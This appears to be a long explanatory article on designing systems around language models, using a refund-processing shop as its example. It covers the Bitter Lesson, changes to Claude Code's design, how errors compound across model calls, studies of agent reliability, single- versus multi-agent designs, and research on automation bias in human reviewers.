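All these comparisons describe models at one moment, and a developer might reasonably ask why anyone should write rules that the next model will make unnecessary. The best-known argument for this view is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and error. He concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods using more computing power eventually work best, by a large margin.

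In chess, many researchers tried to build in human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed the same course two decades later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems that used knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. In the pattern Sutton describes, researchers build in what they know, which helps at first. Progress then stalls, and a breakthrough comes from a rival approach that uses more computing for search or learning. Researchers keep making this mistake because they plan as if computing power were fixed, when its cost has been falling exponentially.

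By this argument, a developer who writes 50 rules for recognising refund requests is repeating the chess researchers' mistake. Hendriks's results partly support it. Within one family of Qwen models, scores rose from 60.0% at 0.8 billion parameters to 90.6% at 27 billion, while the script will stay at 77.1% until somebody improves it. The results from Sada and colleagues fit the argument less well, because models many times larger did no better at sorting news articles.

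The argument is strongest where nobody knows the right rule. No one has a formula for the best move in chess or for turning sound into words, so the researchers' rules were guesses, and a program with enough computing power could improve on them. The refund policy defines the right amount, so there is no guess to improve on. Even the program that beat Kasparov needed exact rules for how a knight moves, and more computing power only improved its choice among legal moves.

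Sutton's argument also fits small classifiers poorly, since they learn from data, as the winning methods in his examples did. The lesson suggests that larger models will overtake small classifiers in time, and on product reviews larger models already have. But Sutton accepts that building in knowledge "always helps in the short term". A shop that needs a working system this year can write its 50 rules and delete them next year with little loss, as long as they are easy to remove.

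### What Anthropic removed from Claude Code

According to Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026), the first internal version of its coding agent, Claude Code, relied on an index of the user's whole project. Before each response, the software searched the index for relevant passages and gave them to the model. This was fast, but the index needed setting up and could break on different computers. Anthropic replaced it with a search tool called Grep and let the model find the passages itself, which the model became much better at over the following year.

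Early models lost track of their tasks, so Anthropic had them keep a to-do list and inserted a reminder every five turns. The reminders led later models to stick to the list even when they should have changed the plan. Anthropic then replaced the list with a tool that lets the model change and delete tasks and share them with other agents.

Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes a clearer case of code that became unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish long tasks too early as it approached the limit on how much text it could handle, so Anthropic added code that cleared the text and let the model start afresh. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer had this problem, so the added code became "dead weight".

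Anthropic earns money when developers use its models more, and it published no measurements for the change in how Claude Code searches. For a related change, it reported that Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, rose from 45.3% to 61.6% when the model could write and run code to filter the results of its own tools.

The search example is also weaker evidence for models over code than it seems. Anthropic let Claude decide what to search for, but the search tool, grep, is ordinary code from the 1970s that finds lines containing a given pattern. The index was the more complicated method, and such systems normally use a model of their own to judge which passages are similar.

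Code that makes up for a model's weakness can become unnecessary when a better model is released, and may then hold the new model back. Code that does an exact task is still needed, because it wasn't written to make up for a weakness. A developer can tell the two apart by imagining a model that never makes a mistake. The refund shop could then delete the code that asks again when an answer is in the wrong format. It would still want the database query and the date rule, because the perfect model would return the same answers more slowly. The Bloomberg team's changes fit this distinction, since the code it relaxed had made up for a weaker model, while its registry look-up did an exact task.

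Some code is worth keeping for safety even if the model usually works without it. Anthropic advises developers to consider separate tools for actions that are hard to reverse, so that ordinary code can ask the user to confirm them and keep a record. In the refund shop, code could also block any refund larger than the original payment. Models are beginning to do some of these safety checks too. In April 2026, Claude Code had an experimental mode in which a second Claude judged whether a command was safe to run. Anthropic recommended it only for tasks whose general direction the user trusts, and added that some high-stakes actions may still warrant separate tools.

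## What happens to reliability as a system makes more model calls?

A refund is correct only if every step behind it is correct. Suppose each model call in the refund system is correct 98% of the time, and a mistake in one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. The first step succeeds on 98% of emails. The second succeeds on 98% of those, which leaves 96.0%, and each further step removes another 2% of what remains. In general, if a task has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ.

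The version with five model calls therefore handles 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, of emails correctly. If the shop uses a model only to classify the email and write the reply, and ordinary code does the other three steps without error, the system gets 96.0% right. Out of 1,000 emails, the first design mishandles about 96 and the second about 40.

| Success rate of each step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
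|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 96.0% | 90.4% | 66.8% | 13.3% |
| 99% | 98.0% | 95.1% | 81.8% | 36.6% |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 98.0% | 90.5% |

Using a better model can help more than removing steps. Five calls that each succeed 99.9% of the time are more reliable together than two calls at 98%. But that level of reliability is hard to confirm. To get 99% of emails right with five calls, the shop needs each call to succeed about 99.8% of the time, and to be reasonably sure that a call is that reliable, it would have to see the call handle roughly 1,500 emails in a row without a mistake. Merging the five calls into one long prompt doesn't avoid the problem, because the model still has to get five things right.

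### Overlapping mistakes, checks and retries

Real mistakes are rarely independent. An email that mentions two orders, for example, might cause errors at several steps. If each of the five calls fails on 2% of emails, the system gets 98% right when they all fail on the same emails and 90% right when no two fail on the same one. The 90.4% figure, which assumes independent errors, is therefore close to the worst possible result for five calls with this error rate.

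The formula also leaves out checks. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, model a step that fails with probability e, followed by a check that catches a share q of the failures and a single retry that fails with probability r. The step ends up wrong with probability

e(1 − q) + e × q × r.

The first term covers failures that the check misses, and the second covers failures that it catches but the retry repeats. If e and r are both 2% and the check catches 90% of failures, the error rate falls to about 0.24%. Five such steps all succeed 98.8% of the time, more often than two unchecked calls do.

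This result assumes that the check doesn't make the same mistakes as the model. If half of the failures have causes that also make the checker fail, it catches only 45% of all failures, and the five-step figure drops to 94.5%. A second model call that reads the same confusing email may well make the same mistake, and so may a retry. Ordinary code is a better checker where the facts are available, because it can confirm that an order number exists and that the order belongs to the person who wrote. A clerk can also check the output, though people miss errors too.

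Asking a model the same question several times and taking the majority answer has a similar limit. If each call is wrong 2% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority vote among three calls is wrong about 0.12% of the time. But if a tenth of the errors come from something that makes every call fail in the same way, no number of votes can bring the error rate below 0.2%.

Even very long chains of model calls can work with enough checking. Anchan and Sen cite an experiment by Meyerson and colleagues in which models completed, without error, a million-step version of Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. With an error rate of one in a million per step, they would have had only a 37% chance of doing so. The researchers gave each step to several fresh model calls, chose the answer by vote, and passed the complete position of the disks to the next step. The puzzle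 suits this method because each step is small and has an exact answer. A short ordinary program can solve it for the same reasons, so the experiment is better evidence that long chains can be reliable than that this task needed a model.

### Two systems with the same accuracy

An average success rate does not show whether a system fails on the same cases every time. One system might always solve the same 60% of tasks and fail the rest, while another might have a 60% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both are 60% accurate, but a company can learn which tasks the first system fails and send those to a person. It can't predict which attempts the second system will fail, and that system's chance of solving a given task three times in a row is only 0.6³, or 21.6%.

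*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton study, includes a measure that separates these cases. The researchers run each task several times, record the share of runs that succeed as p, and average (2p − 1)² over all tasks to get the system's score. In the first system, p is either 1 or 0 for every task, and both values give a score of 1. In the second, p is 0.6 for every task, so the score is (1.2 − 1)², or 0.04.

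Rabanser and colleagues illustrate a low score with an airline's AI agent that approves a refund request three times and denies the same request twice. An airline that treated customers this way could face complaints or legal claims, even if the agent's average performance looked acceptable.

A high consistency score doesn't mean that a system is good, because consistent failure raises the score as much as consistent success. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page gives that old model a score of 0.76 on a customer-service test where its accuracy was 20.5%. Running each task only a few times also tends to inflate the score. With five runs per task, the system that solves each task 60% of the time would average about 0.23 instead of 0.04, because by chance it would solve some tasks four or five times.

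### Fifteen models and twelve measures

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. In τ-bench, agents handle airline customers' requests for refunds, cancellations and changes. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. They ran every task five times and turned off the models' deliberate randomness where the provider allowed it.

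Their twelve measures fall into four groups. Consistency covers whether an agent gets the same result each time, by a similar route and at a similar cost. Robustness covers whether it copes with failing tools, changed data formats and reworded requests. Predictability covers whether its stated confidence matches its results, and safety covers how often and how badly it breaks rules. The overall reliability score averages the first three groups. The researchers report safety separately because an average could obscure a rare disaster.

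Over 24 months of releases, accuracy climbed steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the results, shows accuracy ranging from 16.7% to 80.0% across agents, but overall reliability ranging only from 0.69 to 0.87. No agent scores above 0.87 for consistency of outcomes. An agent would score 0.80 on this measure if it failed one run in five on about three tasks in ten and got the same outcome on every run of each remaining task.

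Part of this gap comes from how the measures work. The weakest agent scores 0.80 for consistency of outcomes largely because it fails so regularly, and an agent's score falls when it starts solving some of those tasks some of the time. Even the least robust agent scores 0.84 for robustness, so newer models had little room to improve on that measure. A customer would still prefer the agent with 80% accuracy. The best-supported finding is the narrower one that accurate agents still vary from run to run and that a company cannot infer their consistency from their accuracy.

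The researchers consider the objection that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway. They agree that a model that always succeeds is consistent, but argue that a company can infer little from this about models that are right 80% of the time. The objection is stronger for easy tasks. If a new model classifies refund emails correctly 99.99% of the time, there is little need to measure its consistency separately.

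Newer models fit the earlier pattern. Princeton added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 to its study, and all four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models. Reliability improved a little on τ-bench, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The newest models in the study predate GPT-6, and Princeton ran each benchmark with only one agent design, so today's best systems may do better.

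When the researchers deliberately made a fifth of tool calls fail, most agents recovered well, for example by retrying, so simple multiplication would overestimate the effect of such failures. But agents were less reliable when somebody merely reworded the instructions, as customers do all the time. For every model, the most common rule violation on τ-bench was a money error, such as an incorrect charge or refund. The refund shop can use ordinary code for that step.

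Rabanser and colleagues also argue that the required reliability depends on whether a person sees the result first. A system that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant for a clerk, but they would not let it act alone. The five-call refund system, at 90.4%, falls into this category.

### Fixed steps or an agent's choice

Letting a model choose the next step adds another source of variation, since it can choose different steps each time. Lwin and Kumar (2026), in *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*, isolated this effect by comparing two versions of a system that translates programs into Python from COBOL, an old language that banks and governments still depend on. Both versions used the same models, prompts, tools and source programs. In one, ordinary code fixed the order of the steps, the checks and the retries.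 In the other, the model chose which tool to use, how to respond to failures and when to stop.

The programs came from a standard suite of 382, with tests that check whether a translation behaves like the original. Lwin and Kumar translated each program several times. The table gives the average share of tests that a translation passed, the share of runs that produced a program with no errors, and a measure of bad runs. This last measure is the 5th percentile of the share of tests passed for each program across its runs, averaged over programs.

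| Model | Who controls the steps | Tests passed | Runs with no errors | Tests passed in bad runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Fixed code | 96.6% | 90.2% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Model | 96.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Fixed code | 96.9% | 91.0% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Model | 96.4% | 93.7% | 95.8% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Fixed code | 96.1% | 87.2% | 95.1% |
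| Grok Code Fast 1 | Model | 95.8% | 90.6% | 94.1% |

Lwin and Kumar emphasise that the fixed version passed slightly more tests and did better in its bad runs, but those advantages are at most one percentage point. With all three models, the model-controlled version produced a fully working program more often, by 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points. For Grok Code Fast 1, that cut unsuccessful runs by about a quarter. A company that needs the whole program to work might reasonably care more about this difference than about the average number of tests passed.

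The two results are compatible because the model-controlled version failed less often but more badly. With Grok, an unsuccessful run failed about 45% of its tests on average when the model was in control, and about 30% when the order was fixed. An agent that can respond to an unexpected error will sometimes complete a translation that a fixed sequence would have abandoned, but it will sometimes end up further from a correct one.

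The fixed version's clearest advantage was cost, since it used up to 3.5 times fewer tokens. In one category of programs, a successful translation cost about $40 with fixed steps and more than $140 with the model in control. Spending the savings on rerunning the fixed version when a translation failed its tests might not help much, because the bad runs were only slightly worse than the average ones, which suggests that the same programs tended to fail each time. A team could instead use the fixed version first and an agent for the programs that fail.

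COBOL translation suits fixed steps because the stages are known in advance and tests can check the result. Lwin and Kumar expect agents to be more useful when the specification is incomplete or the work is exploratory. Lwin is affiliated with Astrio, which publishes the translation software's code. The three models are now about a year old.

### One agent or several

Some systems divide the work among several agents, each with its own prompt and often its own role, such as planner, researcher or critic. This adds model calls and handoffs, in which one agent must pass its findings to the next. Researchers have published conflicting proofs about whether dividing work this way makes results better or worse.

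The case against comes from Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that a single agent can read, and M the message that one agent writes for the next after reading C. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much the second item reveals about the first. Turning C into a message can lose information about the answer but cannot create any. There is also a direct way to see this. An agent that has C could write the message M for itself and then do whatever the second agent would have done with it. The best possible use of C is therefore at least as good as the best possible use of M.

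Tran and Kiela then compared a single agent with five multi-agent designs, including a debate and a chain of workers. They gave every system the same total number of thinking tokens, which are the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. They tested Qwen3, a DeepSeek model and two versions of Gemini 2.5 on questions that required combining several facts. The single agent was the best system, or statistically indistinguishable from the best, at every token budget except the smallest.

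The margins were often small. With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% across the models and question sets, and debate, the best of the multi-agent designs, averaged 38.0%. With 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning, debate averaged 37.0% and the single agent 29.0%. Tran and Kiela also found that the budget settings did not control the Gemini models' thinking precisely. Still, when the two designs tie, the single agent is the better choice because it is simpler to build.

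Earlier studies often reported larger benefits from teams of agents because they compared the team with a single answer from one model. A team makes many more calls, so it may do better just because it has more attempts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single answer and the study also reported a stronger baseline, such as a vote among several answers from one model. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared against the stronger baseline. In results from Choi and colleagues, for example, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a vote among five separate answers without debate 74.7%. This is the same weak-baseline problem as before, except that here both the weak and the strong baseline use a language model.

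### A proof that more agents help

Tang and colleagues have proved that the relative advantage of a multi-agent system grows without limit as a task gets longer. Anchan and Sen explain how the proof works. A single agent succeeds at each step with probability σ, so it completes d steps with probability σᵈ. In the multi-agent system, N agents attempt every step independently, and a selector picks a correct answer with probability r whenever at least one agent has found it. The system completes the task with probability

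[r(1 − (1 − σ)ᴺ)]ᵈ.

Suppose σ is 0.9, there are three agents and r is 0.95. The team then succeeds at each step with probability 0.949. On a 10-step task, the team succeeds 59% of the time and the single agent 35%, so the team is 1.7 times as likely to succeed. On a 50-step task, the team succeeds 7% of the time and the single agent 0.5%, so the team is 14 times as likely to succeed. As tasks get longer, this ratio can grow without limit even though both systems become too unreliable to be useful.

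Anchan and Sen accept that the theorem is correct but argue that it shows the value of repeated attempts, which a single agent could also make. It doesn't show the value of dividing a task, because the agents never hand work to each other. The theorem also doesn't account for the team making three times as many calls at each step. And it assumes that the agents' mistakes are independent, which is unlikely if all three are copies of one model.

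Tran and Kiela's theorem also has a gap, because it compares the best possible use of each text. Real models often get worse as the text grows longer. Tran and Kiela acknowledge this and predict that a team can match or beat a single agent that uses its context poorly. The inequality also assumes that the agents learn nothing new along the way. If one of them looks up a fact that the single agent never sees, its message can contain information that was not in C.

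### When splitting a task pays

Anchan and Sen try to reconcile the two sides by comparing the drawbacks of giving a long task to one agent with those of splitting it between agents. When one agent works alone, its error rate rises as text accumulates, which they call the attention tax. A fresh agent starts with little text but has only its predecessor's note, which may omit something. They call this the handoff tax. Splitting a task helps when the attention tax it avoids is larger than the handoff tax it adds.

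To add up these costs, they use the negative logarithm of each step's chance of success, which turns the multiplication in pⁿ into addition. In the simplest version of the model, this cost rises by a fixed amount λ for every token of context. Each step adds k tokens, each note is s tokens long, and each handoff costs h. A chain of agents that each do one step beats a single agent when the number of steps is greater than

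2(h + λs) ÷ (λk).

Their example is an agent checking a ledger, a list of transactions with a running balance. With 400 tokens per transaction (k), 300-token notes, a handoff penalty (h) of 0.02 and λ equal to 0.000005, the formula gives 21.5, so one agent should handle ledgers of up to 21 transactions. Longer ledgers are worth splitting, but not after every transaction. For long ledgers, the best number of steps per agent is about √(2h ÷ λk), which is between four and five here. If extra text doesn't harm accuracy, λ is zero and splitting never helps, which is Tran and Kiela's result.

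They tested the model with gpt-oss-20b, a small open language model from OpenAI. On ledgers where later entries referred to earlier ones, gpt-oss-20b's error rate per transaction rose from 2.7% when handling fewer than 2,000 tokens to 71% above 36,000. They used this curve and a separate measurement of handoffs to calculate that splitting the work among agents should begin to help at about 10 transactions. Then they compared a single agent with a chain of agents that each handled five transactions, on 100 ledgers of each length.

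| Transactions in the ledger | Final balance right, one agent | Final balance right, chain of agents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

The chain outperformed the single agent at every length, and the model's predictions were within nine percentage points on a closely related measure of success. This support is encouraging but limited, because Anchan and Sen tested one small language model on one task, and no ledger was short enough to show a single agent winning. They also settled some details of the analysis after all the runs were complete, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance.

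The table also illustrates design overreliance, although the experiment wasn't about that. Splitting the work raised the success rate on the longest ledgers from zero to 10%, while ordinary code would have added up every ledger correctly. The researchers chose the task because its exact answers make errors easy to measure. But a developer who added more agents to solve this problem in a real product would be improving a design that should have been replaced with ordinary code.

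Mistakes also spread through the ledgers. Some transactions were fees calculated as a percentage of the balance. When the preceding balance was right, the chain of agents got about 5% of fees wrong, whether early or late in the ledger. When it was wrong, 283 of 340 late fees were wrong too, even if the agent did the arithmetic correctly. Checking the balance after each handoff would stop one error from causing dozens more.

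A long prompt can make a model less reliable at following format instructions without making its answers less accurate. In a pilot with the same model, Anchan and Sen put up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text between the instructions and an arithmetic problem. The share of wrong answers stayed at around 5%, but the share of responses without an answer on a line in the required format rose from zero in the shortest cases to 25.5% in the longest. The number was right in 47 of those 51 failures. Software that reads only the required line would have rejected them all, and repeating the instruction next to the question might have prevented many of them.

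### What gets lost between agents

In this model, the benefit comes from the fresh start, so a single agent that writes itself a note and clears its context would gain just as much as two agents. The design of the split matters too. Anchan and Sen describe a test by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which the model had to match investors' transactions with long tables of prices. GPT-5 scored 57.0 with a vote among repeated answers. A system designed by experts, which gave each investor's transactions to separate agents and used ordinary code to fix the order of the steps, raised the score to 96.5 for about 16% more money. Six frameworks that organise agents automatically gained at most 6.6 points on the same task, at two to five times the cost. The experts' design barely helped the older GPT-4o, which went from 22.1 to 22.6, because splitting a task cannot help a model that already fails on the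 short pieces.

Losses compound across handoffs between agents, as they do across steps. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) examined 16,082 handoffs and estimated that a finding survives a handoff only 57.1% of the time, even when it is the only item an agent has to pass on. At that rate, 33% of findings would survive two layers of agents and 19% would survive three. In a separate set of 1,012 recorded runs, about one brief in 16 gave an agent the wrong goal. Layers can still help, according to the paper, because they keep the top agent's context short. It calculates that two or three layers are best at typical sizes, but that at equal cost, two outperform one only when there are more than about 400 findings.

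Teams of agents can also work in parallel, which may save time even when it doesn't improve accuracy. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025) proves that if the amount agents need to communicate stays fixed as a task grows, a single agent can already solve the task in a fixed number of steps. Adding agents to such a task therefore can't give a speedup that keeps growing with the task.

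How much information is lost at a handoff depends heavily on what the agents are required to pass on. In the ledger experiment, Anchan and Sen told each agent exactly what its note should contain, including the balance and every unresolved entry, and the balance survived in 299 of 300 test handoffs. The refund shop could do the same between its model calls by passing the order number, request type and delivery date as labelled fields instead of a written summary. Ordinary code could then check each field before the next step uses it. The emails are short, so a team of agents would reduce the attention tax very little and would add a handoff tax to every refund.

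## Do people catch the model's errors?

Many AI-centred designs rely on a person to correct the model's mistakes. In the refund shop, a clerk could read each email and approve or change the amount the model proposes. How well this works depends on how many errors the clerk notices. Psychologists were studying similar questions long before language models existed, mostly with pilots and doctors.

Automation bias has two sides, called errors of commission and errors of omission. The clerk makes an error of commission by approving the model's $80 when the rule allows only $40. An error of omission could occur if the model labels a refund request as a late parcel. The email then never enters the refund queue, and a clerk who relies on the queue won't look for it.

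### Students with a fallible aid

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a founding experiment on both errors in 1999. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes how 80 students each flew eight short flights on a simple simulator. They steered with a joystick and had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The researchers warned them the aid could make mistakes but said the gauges and map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six.

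Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, even though the gauges or map contradicted it. Almost a quarter of these students followed all six wrong instructions.

The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.7 for those without it, because they did much better when the aid was right. But a student who always followed it would have scored 88, so the students added almost nothing to the aid's accuracy even though they had perfect instruments. Yet on average they guessed that about 18% of its instructions were wrong, when the true figure was 6%.

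Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, although they said afterwards that the message alone was not enough evidence of a fire. In a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots who described their decisions were likely to remember confirming signs that had not been there. A reviewer's report that they checked something is therefore weak evidence that they did.

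### Limited attention

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed such experiments and explained their results by limited attention. Complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely than it requires. It occurs when people have several tasks at once and checking the system competes with manual work. Skitka's students, for example, had to steer continuously, and the aid let them look at the gauges less often. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. People can also check the correct gauge but, through inattention, not notice that it contradicts the advice.

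In 2012, Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt reviewed 74 studies, many of them about software that advises doctors. In the studies whose results they could combine, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. If doctors made mistakes in 20% of cases without advice, they would make them in about 25% with wrong advice. This effect is much smaller than the simulator results might suggest. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* cites the review among research showing that people who are confident in their own decisions are less likely to follow automation uncritically.

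### Wrong advice from AI

A 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate in medicine. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

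| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. These figures are a poor guide to ordinary practice, because the study didn't use a real product and a hospital would be unlikely to keep one that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. The suggestions were also just categories on a standard scale, whereas a language model can write paragraphs of explanation.

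Ibrahim and colleagues argue that fluent text makes errors harder to detect. A language model can state an invented fact as fluently as a true one, add citations, and agree with what the user already believes. In one example they describe, lawyers submitted a court brief containing six cases that a model had made up. The argument is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the studies it reviewed did not directly test whether fluent language increases automation bias.

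A trial in Pakistan did use a language model's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the trial ran from June to August 2025 and recruited doctors from several medical institutions. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult advice from GPT-4o. One group received advice without errors, while the other received advice with clinically significant mistakes that the researchers had inserted. About 70% of participants consulted the advice, and the group with flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

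The training therefore did not make the doctors immune to bad advice. But the trial compared bad advice with good advice, not with no advice, so the benefit of good advice may explain part of the difference. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an experiment with 223 health professionals that separated the effects of good and bad advice. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, and incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were without any.

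Outside medicine, the effort of making a correction seems to matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work, and people who viewed AI more favourably also corrected fewer. A review screen with a one-click "approve" button and a five-field correction form would therefore encourage the clerk to approve.

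Bengio and colleagues conclude that evidence of automation bias in work with generative AI has accumulated, but the size and persistence of the bias vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. They found little long-term research. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that most randomised trials of diagnostic help from language models have used written cases or structured tasks. Checking the model's answers may be easier for a doctor reading invented cases, because no patients are waiting, but it may also seem less important, because no real patient can be harmed.

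### Too little reliance

People can also ignore advice that is better than their own judgement. A 2024 trial gave 50 doctors up to an hour to diagnose as many as six written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors who could use a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Many of the doctors with access to the model therefore either did not get its best answers or did not accept them.

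The result depends on the task. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* contrasts this trial with a later one on treatment decisions, in which a language model improved doctors' performance. Even in the later trial, doctors using the model did no better than the model alone.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) measured reliance by how much money people bid to use an AI tool. They first showed 577 US adults ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The rules made it in participants' interest to bid exactly what that chance was worth to them.

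Someone who expected the same success rate as in the demonstration, and cared only about average winnings, would have bid 45, 35 or 25 cents, depending on the number of failures. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. Participants bid less when there were more failures, but their bids fell by only six cents while the tool's value by this calculation fell by 20. They also undervalued the best version most. Some caution was reasonable, because participants had to write their own prompts and might have done it badly.

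Anthis and colleagues expected people to lose more confidence in a tool that failed on easy diagrams than in one that failed on hard ones. The bids, 23 and 25 cents, were too close to show a difference. If reviewers behave the same way, seeing a model fail at something simple may not make them check it more closely.

### The arithmetic of review

The earlier formula for a checked step gets simpler when the checker is a person who corrects every error they notice. If a share e of outputs is wrong and the reviewer catches a share d of those errors, the share still wrong after review is

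e(1 − d).

Suppose the refund model gets 100 amounts wrong in every 1,000 emails and the clerk catches 80 of them, so 20 wrong refunds go out. A better model that makes 20 errors per 1,000 would reduce this to four if the clerk still caught 80%. But the clerk may become less careful as errors become rarer.

| Model errors per 1,000 emails | Share the clerk catches | Wrong refunds sent |
|---|---|---|
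| 100 | 80% | 20 |
| 20 | 80% | 4 |
| 20 | 40% | 12 |
| 40 | 30% | 28 |

In the third row, the model makes a fifth as many errors, but the shop still sends 60% as many wrong refunds. In the last row, the model makes fewer than half as many errors as in the first row, but the shop sends more wrong refunds because the clerk has almost stopped checking. These catch rates are invented, and no study in this literature seems to have measured how the catch rate changes when one language model replaces another.

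Research on visual search offers a rough guide. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Out of 1,000 pictures, that is 35 missed tools in the first case and three in the second. The number of tools fell by a factor of 50, but the number of misses fell by a factor of only about 12. If reviewers of AI output behave similarly, a model that makes fewer errors will still reduce the number that reviewers miss, but by a smaller factor.

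There are other reasons to expect the catch rate to fall. A reviewer who has approved 200 correct amounts in a row has learned that checking rarely finds anything. PSQH cites research in which people questioned an automated system less once they thought it was right at least 70% of the time. As models improve, the obvious mistakes may also disappear first, leaving the subtle ones. Reviewers can also lose practice. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after their clinics introduced it.

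Checking less is sometimes the right response to a better model. Suppose a check costs the shop 25 cents for 30 seconds of the clerk's time, a wrong refund costs $20 on average, and the clerk catches 80% of errors. If the model's error rate is e, each check saves an average of e × 0.8 × $20, which is more than 25 cents only if e is above about 1.6%. Below that rate, checking every email costs more than the errors it prevents. The clerk overrelies on the model only by skipping checks that are worth making. The threshold would be far lower for a drug dose, where a single error could kill someone.

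The formula also assumes that the reviewer never changes a correct output. If reviewers wrongly change a share f of the correct ones, the final error rate is

e(1 − d) + f(1 − e).

If a model gets 10 of every 1,000 refund amounts wrong, a clerk who catches half of those errors but spoils 1% of the correct amounts will leave about 15 wrong refunds, five more than with no review. The doctors who did worse than the model available to them may have had this problem. As models improve, the reviewer's own mistakes matter more, because there are fewer model errors to catch and more correct answers to spoil.

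### Remedies and their costs

Telling students that they must verify the aid's directions, the easiest remedy, did not significantly reduce either kind of error in Skitka's second experiment, which used the same simulator with 144 students. Neither did having some of them work in pairs or displaying the word "Verify" beside each direction. Students who were taught about automation bias and its two kinds of error followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after the usual training, but they were no better at noticing events that the aid had missed.

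The evidence on accountability is mixed. Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, cites a flight-simulation experiment in which making participants responsible for their overall performance or for accurate decisions reduced automation bias. A shop might therefore catch more errors by judging clerks on the accuracy of their refunds than by adding their names to an approval log.

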